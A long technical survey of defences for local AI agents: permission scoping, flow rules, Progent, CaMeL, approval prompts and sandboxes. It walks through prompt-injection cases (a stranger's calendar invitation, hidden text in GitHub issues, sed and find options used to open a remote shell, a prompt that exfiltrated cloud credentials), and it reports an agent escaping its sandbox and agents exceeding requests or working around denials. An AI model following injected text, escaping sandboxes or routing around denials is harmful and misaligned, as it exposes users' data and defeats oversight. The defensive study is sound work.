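The principle of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* states that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It also lists complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object.

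An agent with ambient authority gets its permissions from the user's account rather than from its task, so an agent that needs only to create one folder can also read the user's tax returns.

Most desktop programs break the principle in this way, but a local agent also breaks it internally, because its parts share the user's authority with no boundary between them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, which other programs can't normally read. None of the four agents separates its tools in this way, so the output of one tool can influence how the agent uses the next. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input, and control file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes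 incoming text. IronClaw runs some tools in a sandbox and NemoClaw runs the whole agent in one, but neither keeps one tool's output away from the next.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) ran a small experiment on what agents do when they have more permissions than their task requires. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it through four scenarios, ten times each, without defences. In one scenario, the agent used the command line in four of the ten runs, although the file tools would have been enough. In another, it accessed secrets stored in its environment variables in all ten runs. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these problems, so the rates don't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

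### What an audit of OpenClaw's code found

OpenClaw's advisories show how often the parts of such an agent fail. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 of the 602 that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 of the 446 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

The researchers' audit tool, ClawAudit, searches source code for five categories of fault, using rules written for two existing scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL.

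| Category | Typical fault | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or memory as if it were trusted | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | The model's output changes a command or a file path | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | An action reaches beyond its folder or sandbox | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | The agent leaks a secret or fetches an address it should refuse | 13 | 7 |
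| Authentication and authorisation | A caller gets access without the right to it | 9 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues count advisories by type of weakness, but not by category. Authorisation bypass was the most common weakness, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (reaching a file outside the permitted folder) with 31 and command injection with 30. These counts are more informative than the numbers of rules, which reflect how many forms a fault takes in code.

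The researchers wrote ClawAudit's rules from advisories published before April and tested them on the 217 published later. Semgrep found 21.7% of these with its standard rules and 66.8% when ClawAudit's rules were added. The same addition raised CodeQL's detection rate from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since an advisory counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed.

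The two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on OpenClaw's live code from June 2026. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each scanner, and only three in each sample were correct, a precision of 12%. They counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

ClawAudit did worst where a fault depends on what the developer intended. A list of forbidden commands that lacks an entry looks the same as a correct one, and the tool found at most half of these cases. Better scanning can't fix that unless someone writes down what each part of the agent should be able to do. Developers will also keep missing bugs, which is a reason to limit the damage from each one. For example, a fault in the code that assembles prompts would matter much less if that code couldn't run commands.

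### Ways to narrow an agent's authority

The simplest limit is a set of permissions for each tool. A weather tool, for example, gets network access but no access to email. IronClaw has a coarse version, with four permissions for the tools it runs in a sandbox. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a stricter one, in which the agent could call only the functions its task needed. It reports that the operating system's kernel refused all 2,095 calls to other functions recorded during attacks. Per-tool permissions do little to limit a command runner, though, because permission to run commands allows nearly everything.

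Developers can also narrow the credentials an agent uses. Goel recommends replacing broad company credentials with tokens limited to the requesting user's permissions. On a personal laptop those permissions are already too wide, so the token should cover a single service, such as reading the calendar, and expire soon. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token like the one OpenClaw's dashboard leaked. It helps less against prompt injection, because the agent follows the injected text while its token is still valid.

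A finer limit restricts the arguments of a call, such as the recipient of a payment. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a rule that allowed payments only to known payees, and the rule blocked seven calls that attackers had prompted. Checking who sent each message made no difference in this test, because the injected request and the user's own came from the same identity. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into similar rules, but in its banking tests some injected instructions still led to payments, though only to payees the user already knew.

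Finally, a rule can restrict the flow of information between tools, for example by stopping an agent from running commands once it has read text from an outsider. LayerX found no such limit between the calendar and the command runner. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested flow rules with five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data. On average, the rules cut attack success by 23.7% and raised task success by 12.7%, probably because an agent that isn't carrying out the attacker's task is more likely to finish the user's. With Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect, the rules stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions.

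Flow rules have to list the dangerous combinations of actions, and the people who write them can miss some. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's call into the agent's work. Four of the successful attacks (22%) worked because the policy had no rule for that pair of actions.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a flow rule simple enough to apply without any special software. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

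- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally shouldn't work unsupervised. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer could remove the untrusted input by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove the private data by running it on an account that has none, or restrict its communication by requiring a person to approve each new message it sends.

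A local agent with full system privileges can read the user's files (property B in Meta's rule) and run commands (property C) as soon as it starts. Under the rule, it should therefore read nothing that an outsider wrote. That excludes most web pages, emails and calendars, so connecting a calendar gives the agent all three properties.

The rule is less convincing for agents that have only A and C, because an attacker who can't read private data may still delete files or send spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover every threat and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its outside connections before it opens internal systems.

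### Progent: a policy that can only shrink without approval

Researchers at Berkeley and two other universities built a system that writes a separate policy for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice.

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
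2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that the agent can message only that account, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

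Ordinary code, not a model, determines whether a change widens the policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing P blocks. A logic solver can check this exactly because the rules contain only tool names and conditions on arguments. An injection may cause the model to propose a wider policy, but the proposal still goes to the approver.

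With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

The headline results provide little evidence about the solver because Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every request, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against silent widening therefore blocked nothing in those tests. The low attack success rates mainly show that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies. The first policy, without later changes, already cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed every rule, attack success fell to zero, but a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more attentive than someone trying to finish their work.

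Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task already requires. Its easiest installation method, a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to keep untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the design. One model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model processes the outside data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

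Suppose the user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the new client whose address is in them. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the notes there. An injection in the notes can't add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The labels guard against this by recording that the address came from an untrusted document, so the interpreter can refuse to send the notes there.

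*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without the label checks, and 138 of 141 injections in one group of tests succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as comparable task performance with nearly all attacks eliminated. In the later tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59, and each let some attacks through. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a completion rate of about 30% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, less than half that of an undefended agent. These papers all promote systems of their own, and the SecureClaw comparison had to adapt CaMeL's code to a different test setup, so the figures may somewhat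 understate CaMeL's performance. A small model like GPT-4o-mini may also struggle to write a correct program before seeing any data. Still, several groups found a large loss, as one would expect when an agent has to plan without seeing the data.

CaMeL also has trouble with requests that let a document decide what to do. In the LLMbda tests without label checks, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned whatever the quarantined model read into tool calls, which let the attacker's text choose the actions. The paper notes that four independent systems have trouble with the same small set of cases, and suggests that this is a limit of flow rules in general.

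Protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), two agents both use CaMeL, but the label marking text as untrusted is lost when one passes text to the other. The first agent reads a poisoned database and includes the text in a task for an email agent. The email agent's planner trusts the task, so it follows the injected instruction and sends private information to the attacker.

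### A policy for a calendar and a code folder

An assistant might manage a user's calendar and a folder called Projects, where the user keeps their own code. A program between the model and its tools checks each request. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes such a checker, which allows an action, denies it or asks the user. The policy below adds a flow rule. When the calendar connector returns an event that somebody else organised, the checker marks the session, and the right-hand column applies until the session ends.

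| Action | Unmarked session | Marked session |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Allow | Allow |
| Add an event that only the user can see | Allow | Allow |
| Add or change an event that others can see | Ask | Ask |
| Read files in Projects | Allow | Allow |
| Create a folder in Projects, with a plain name | Allow | Allow |
| Change files in Projects | Allow | Ask |
| Run the project's tests | Allow | Deny |
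| Download code, or run any other command | Ask | Deny |
| Change the agent's settings, this policy or the command line's start-up files | Deny | Deny |
| Anything else | Deny | Deny |

Permission rules can easily overlook an agent's own settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientists in which agents may edit files in the project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Its developers added this rule because an agent that can change its own configuration can change its permissions.

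LayerX's invitation would now fail:

1. The user asks the assistant to check the latest events and take care of them.
2. The connector returns the "Task Management" event. The organiser is a stranger, so the checker marks the session.
3. The model follows the event's text and asks to download the code. The checker denies the request.
4. The model asks to run the build file. The checker denies this too.
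5. The assistant reports that an invitation asked for a download and that the policy doesn't allow it.

If the note was genuine, the user can open a new session and ask for the build directly. The assistant can still carry out the harmless request to create a folder named after Thursday's meeting, because the stranger supplies only the name and the checker refuses names containing characters that could lead outside Projects. Waiting for the user to say "thanks", as in the attack on Gemini, wouldn't help the attacker, because the mark lasts for the whole session.

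The other designs handle this invitation less well. Per-tool permissions wouldn't stop it if the user had set the command runner to "always allow". Progent would treat the download as a request to widen the policy, so the outcome would depend on the approver. CaMeL's planner couldn't determine in advance what "take care of it" involves, so it would probably either fail or write the kind of loop described above.

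The policy also has gaps. With the user's approval, an assistant in a marked session could save the stranger's text in a file, and a later session would treat that text as the user's own. To prevent this, the checker would need to mark files as well as sessions. The policy counts an invitation from a colleague's hijacked account as an outsider's text, but it would not count text that someone else adds to an event the user organised.

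The biggest problem is that the policy treats everything in the Projects folder as the user's own writing, when most code folders contain libraries and README files by other people. Treating those files as outside text would mark nearly every coding session and stop the assistant from running tests, but ignoring them would leave it open to the README attack. Splitting the assistant in two would protect the code from invitations if the calendar half could pass on only dates and titles. The coding half would still read strangers' files, so the operating system would need to limit what a command can reach once it runs.

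Rules that match the text of commands are also hard to get right. AgentWall's default policy made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests. In the other, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of asking the user, because a rule against erasing the whole disk matched the start of the folder's path. That mistake was harmless, but a rule that matches too little would let a dangerous command through.

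### What a person can judge from an approval prompt

Approval prompts are a separate control because they leave the agent's authority unchanged and add a human decision. The idea is at least as old as Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, whose glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that must be followed before access and so introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

People can judge whether to approve an action when the prompt shows the detail that matters, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Commands are much harder to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it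 allows any code in the script to run.

LayerX's build command would have looked just as ordinary, and reading it carefully wouldn't have revealed what was in the downloaded files. It would have been more useful for the user to know that the idea came from a stranger's invitation, which a system that tracks where text comes from could include in the approval prompt.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete the task after a user denies a request. Some participants also described agents that did more than the user wanted inside the permitted folder, where no prompt would appear.

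### How often people click Allow

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is how often they approve dangerous commands.

Hyrax, a website for developers, reports on an Anthropic test in which people faced 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Plans are easier to understand than commands and appear less often, so asking users to approve plans may be a better use of their attention. But a plan can't show what an injection will make the agent do later.

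Many people respond to the prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent work instead of approving each step, which is reasonable as long as they keep watching.

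In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code plans other than Enterprise. A classifier, a model that judges each action, replaces most of the approval prompts. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since its customers get more work done when Claude stops less often, but that interest doesn't easily explain such a large difference from 13.6%.

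The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker who can send many invitations needs only one to work. When Anthropic launched the feature, it recommended using it in isolated environments and warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous, which it very much is in a request like "Take care of it."

Reducing the number of prompts may do more good than improving each one. Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it approved commands automatically inside a sandbox, according to Anthropic's figures in the *Reframing* paper. The worked policy also limits prompts to a few actions whose effects a person can see, such as changing a shared event, and denies the download instead of leaving the decision to a tired user.

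### Can anyone write the policy in advance?

The main objection to permission scoping is that nobody can foresee what a useful agent will need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's latest request. If the user asks it to comment on an issue in the code-hosting service GitLab, it needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it needs different permissions, and by then it has read text from strangers. Clearing its memory between the two tasks would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

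CaMeL plans everything in advance and fails to complete many tasks. People want agents so that they can make vague requests, but these are also the most dangerous ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

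Even a clear policy can go wrong when someone turns it into rules. In the NOMOS tests, a malicious calendar event got past the defence with both models tested because the rule was weaker than the written sentence it came from.

But the objection doesn't hold for every kind of policy. Progent kept task success about level by letting the policy change during the task, and the flow rules in *Environment Steering* raised it. Task success also depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that suggests a permitted alternative when it blocks an action. Without those suggestions, its agent completed only 35% of a set of simulated office tasks, although no attack succeeded with or without them. A policy that only blocks actions will therefore seem to reduce task success more than it has to.

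AgentDojo results should be read with caution because the benchmark's tasks are short, which favours systems that must predict what the agent will need, and its standard attacks are out of date. *APPA* leaves the benchmark out partly because leading models now resist those attacks with no defence at all, as did the two 2026 models in the aiAuthZ tests. Progent's reduction in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore overstates what it would add to a current model. Newer attacks still sometimes work. AutoDojo, which generates its own attacks, succeeded 8.2% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro even with an injection filter, and that filter cut the model's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

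A policy can also be useful without predicting the task. The rule that stopped LayerX's invitation forbids one combination, running commands after reading a stranger's text, so a user who wants the build has to ask for it in a new session. That seems a small inconvenience for someone who mainly wants help with a calendar, but it would be too much for a developer whose agent reads other people's code all day.

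## Sandboxing the agent and its extensions

Where a flow rule would be too strict, a sandbox can still limit what each running command reaches. The limit applies whether the model followed an injected instruction, made a mistake or ran a library with a back door.

Better-trained models reduce the need for sandboxing but don't remove it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

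### Where the boundary lies

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ in where they block forbidden requests, and therefore in what has to fail before an attacker can escape.

An agent program can itself sandbox the tools it runs. IronClaw runs some tools as WebAssembly, a code format that a host program executes. These tools can only call functions that IronClaw provides, which limit them to a workspace folder and a list of web addresses. To get around these limits, an attacker would need a bug in the WebAssembly runtime or in one of those functions, or a tool that runs outside WebAssembly. Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw doesn't use WebAssembly for tools it calls through an MCP server, so such a tool is easy to find. Developers also have to build their tools for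 WebAssembly, so existing desktop extensions wouldn't run in it unchanged.

The kernel can enforce the sandbox. On Linux, a program can use Landlock to give up access to files and network ports, and seccomp to block system calls it doesn't need. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. Most ordinary programs run under these limits without changes, and the user needs no administrator rights. The confined program still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a kernel bug can let it out, but a rule that permits too much is a more likely failure.

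A container gives a program its own files, process list and network, but shares the computer's kernel. An attacker can escape through a kernel bug, or may not need to escape if the owner has put a sensitive folder or password inside. Someone also has to build and update the container's image, the package of software it starts from. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the real one, which strengthens the container but slows system calls and breaks some build tools.

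A microVM is a virtual machine with its own minimal kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel must also compromise the program that runs the virtual machine to reach the rest of the computer. But the isolation also separates the agent from the user's normal environment. A Linux microVM can't test a Mac application, and an employer's security software can't monitor what happens inside.

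In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give rough start-up times of 6 milliseconds for their own kernel-based sandbox, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for the Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. They describe benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are less certain. If those figures are roughly right, start-up time is not a reason to choose a container over a microVM.

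A capable model may also try to escape its sandbox on its own. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### What isolation stopped, and what attackers reached without it

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox by attempting to overwrite the agent's code, change its configuration, extract its system prompt, and read its environment variables and stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw. None worked on Nanobot, but the researchers had turned on a sandbox that is normally off.

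Sandboxing made no difference to an attack that got agents to message people they had no reason to contact. The attack worked on all four agents because they are allowed to send messages.

A container can also provide little isolation. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two tests their team at IBM ran in 2025 on proprietary, cloud-hosted agents.

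One agent fixed bugs that people reported on GitHub. Anyone who could open a bug report could hide instructions in it with formatting that made them invisible on the page but left them in the text the model read. The agent could run only approved commands, but these included sed and find, two common file tools with little-known options for starting other programs. Researchers used these options to open a connection from the agent's container to their own server, which gave them a command line inside the container. From there they reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories registered with the agent.

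The other product let customers build their own agents and run Python code. When the researchers asked for code that would open a similar connection, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The container had no limit on outbound connections and blocked few system calls. The researchers found certificates and the addresses of internal services inside it. Files also persisted from one container to the next, so one customer might have read files left by another customer's agent.

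The company's monitoring flagged none of the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service. Similarly, a gateway may trust a connection because it comes from 127.0.0.1.

Eykholt and colleagues had the GitHub agent's source code, which sped up their work. Neither product ran on a desktop. On a laptop, the equivalent of the cloud storage would be the folders and keys the owner had shared with the container. Blocking unapproved outbound connections would have prevented the remote command line in both cases, even if every other fault had remained.

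### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

Sandlock is a Linux sandbox for agents that run many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute. Its design depends on when the answer to a request is known. The kernel enforces rules that Sandlock can settle before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. A supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, decides the rest. To start a command, Sandlock works like this:

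1. It creates a new process, which waits.
2. The process gives up access to everything that the Landlock rules don't allow, then installs a seccomp filter.
3. The supervisor attaches itself to the filter and lets the command start.
4. The kernel allows or refuses most system calls by itself. It pauses the few that need a decision and passes them to the supervisor.

The supervisor, for example, handles connections to named servers. It looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and keeps the address, so an attacker can't use DNS rebinding to point the name to a different address later.

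A hostile program can exploit the time between the supervisor's check of a paused request and the kernel's use of it. The program asks to connect to a permitted address, waits for the supervisor to check it, and then uses another thread to replace the address before the kernel reads it. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. If the owner wants to inspect a command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every process that could change them, and refuses the command if it can't.

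The owner can also tighten the rules while a task is running. Installing a package needs the network, but testing it usually doesn't, so the supervisor can cut the connection when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal of what it is, because an attacker can rename it. A malicious package could also act during installation, while the network is still available.

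Sandlock can also give each step of a task its own limits. One step might read private files without network access and pass its result to another that has network access but can't open the files. The kernel enforces this separation, which CaMeL assumes. Sandlock doesn't check what passes between the steps, so a hijacked first step could still send private data or misleading text to the next.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. Over a task with 100 commands, Sandlock would add half a second and Docker roughly 26 seconds. But the Docker figure assumes a new container for every command, and an agent that keeps one container open for the whole session has the start-up delay only once.

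The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of its normal speed. However, this test used only fixed rules. When the supervisor had to check every message, the time for a round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker added no measurable delay. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible for an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for a model's reply.

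There is less evidence for Sandlock's security than for its speed. Wang and Zheng report ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and Sandlock applied its rules correctly in all ten. These checks show that the rules work on a program that doesn't try to get around them. Wang and Zheng's threat model excludes kernel bugs, and they recommend a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine.

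### SideKernel: a virtual machine on a Mac

SideKernel runs Claude Code in a small Linux virtual machine on a Mac. Prasakis built it because macOS had few open-source sandboxes of this kind, and those were awkward to use.

When the user types a command in a project folder, SideKernel starts a new virtual machine and shares only that folder with it. Claude can ask for another file, and the user approves the request in a window outside the sandbox, so a script in the virtual machine can't click the approval button the way a script did in the attack on Dispatch. The user can save installed software for the next session. SideKernel also copies Claude's plugins and skills from the Mac into the virtual machine.

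Prasakis's evaluation uses 23 feature tests, such as whether the user can paste a screenshot, and gives no start-up time or other measure of speed. SideKernel and the free, closed-source Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, and three similar products passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and also chose and ran the tests, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

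Automatic port forwarding is convenient but weakens the boundary. When a program opens a port inside the virtual machine, it also gets the same port on the Mac's loopback address. Prasakis lists this as an accepted risk, since a hostile agent could offer malicious services there. The agent could also bypass the browser's permission prompt, which doesn't apply to pages served from localhost.

### How many people use a sandbox

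Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were running their agent in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxing to be less common among all users. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The question may also have missed some sandboxes. Seven of the 35 respondents who "never" used one said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them would raise the share to 49%, but some of them may not have had the sandbox on, since most respondents used Claude Code, where it is off by default.

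Lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered a sandbox, and only 4 had looked into one and found it too hard. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about setting everything up again, getting local ports to work and sharing files with the host.

### What products do by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation as of early December 2026. Once the user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, and they need approval for each new internet domain. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks access.

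Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, normally with the user's approval. But if the user has a rule allowing that command, the rule also covers the retry, and the user isn't asked. The user can turn off both behaviours.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic also offers a separate runtime, still a research preview, that can sandbox an entire agent or a single MCP server without a container. Claude Desktop doesn't sandbox desktop extensions this way.

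Anthropic weakened the isolation of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because of practical problems. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A fault in the virtual machine then made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local MCP servers, some of which needed databases or other programs on the host.

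Anthropic says moving the main program had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems a little optimistic, because the application now checks which files the agent opens, and a bug in that check could expose files that the old virtual machine couldn't access.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that Cowork sessions now run on the company's servers by default, and that on the Pro and Max plans only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026 still run locally. A cloud session can reach the user's computer through the desktop app, but only for connected folders and permitted tools.

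| Product | Default | What runs outside the sandbox | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on macOS and Linux | Sandbox off | Everything; if the user turns it on, file tools, MCP servers and hooks | December 2026 |
| Claude Code on Windows | No sandbox, except in the Linux subsystem WSL2 | Everything | December 2026 |
| Claude Desktop extensions | No sandbox | The whole extension | December 2026 |
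| Claude Cowork, cloud session | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Anything the session reaches through the desktop app | Since October 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, local session | Virtual machine for code | The main program, file tools and local MCP servers | Since October 2026 |
| OpenClaw | No sandbox for the main session | Everything in that session | February and May 2026 |
| NemoClaw | Whole agent in an OpenShell container | The local model server, if the user chooses one | August 2026 |

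OpenAI's Codex also has a built-in sandbox, which Prasakis groups with those that don't use a separate kernel. Running MCP servers under a separate Windows account doesn't help with desktop extensions, because that setup doesn't support bundles.

OpenShell restricts more than the others by default. It keeps OpenClaw from changing its own configuration and system files, and filters its network traffic through a gateway. Even so, 11 of the 16 attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried worked on NemoClaw, most of them by moving data between users or tools within the sandbox.

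### An extension that needs the user's real files

An extension that tidies the Documents folder needs write access to it. Once the owner grants that access, the sandbox protects only the rest of the computer.

Narrower kinds of access reduce the damage. Cowork can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletion, although an attacker may still be able to destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. Sandlock can hold all changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. The user is likely to notice if a task that should have changed three files has changed 3,000, but may miss one altered line in a long document. Discarding the changes also doesn't undo anything the program has sent over the network.

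A sandboxed command can also escape later through a folder it can write to. Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, can run scripts called hooks at set moments. If a sandboxed command planted a hook in the project, the user's next commit would run it with full privileges. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to hooks, shell start-up files and its own settings, even inside the project folder.

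On Linux, the separate runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so files created later are not on it. Anthropic therefore advises users to review anything the session creates after launch, such as a newly downloaded repository. No such list can cover the project's ordinary code. If a user lets an agent edit a program and then runs that program outside the sandbox, the agent's changes run with full privileges.

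Some extensions need access to other applications more than to files. The three that Koi attacked used AppleScript to control other Mac applications. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the messages that AppleScript uses for this, so those extensions would need an exception to work inside it. Anthropic warns that this exception would let sandboxed commands start other applications outside the sandbox. A better design might put most of the extension inside the sandbox and leave outside only a small helper that can do one thing, such as open a web page.

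### A sandboxed agent with a valid login

A sandbox does little to protect accounts that the agent is signed in to elsewhere. If an agent in a microVM has a token for the user's email and follows an injected instruction to forward a message, limits on file access don't stop it, and the mail service accepts the request because the login is valid. Itach and Luz make the same point about NemoClaw.

A credential broker deals with part of this by keeping the password or token outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an optional version:

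1. The user marks a GitHub token as masked, and sandboxed commands see a meaningless placeholder instead.
2. A command sends GitHub a request that contains the placeholder.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, swaps in the real token and forwards the request.

An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it from another computer. SideKernel does something similar for the user's Claude login. Cowork's cloud sessions make connector calls from outside the sandbox, so the tokens never enter it. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real credential, which makes the proxy a valuable target.

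But a broker will also add the real token when an attacker prompts the agent to send a request to an approved server. To prevent misuse, the proxy has to check what the request does. Sandlock's network rules can distinguish web requests by method and path, so an owner could allow an agent to read bug reports but not to publish code. For email, it would be useful to limit the recipients, but a rule about web addresses may not be able to set that limit.

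### Why network limits matter as much as file limits

A sandbox can stop data theft by preventing an agent from either reading the data or sending it out. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a plausible request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

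A filter for prompt injection had little to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Claude Code's sandbox, in its default settings, would also have let the command read the credentials. The limit on outbound connections would have been the only barrier, and if the sandbox asked about new domains, a user who trusted the colleague might have approved the connection.

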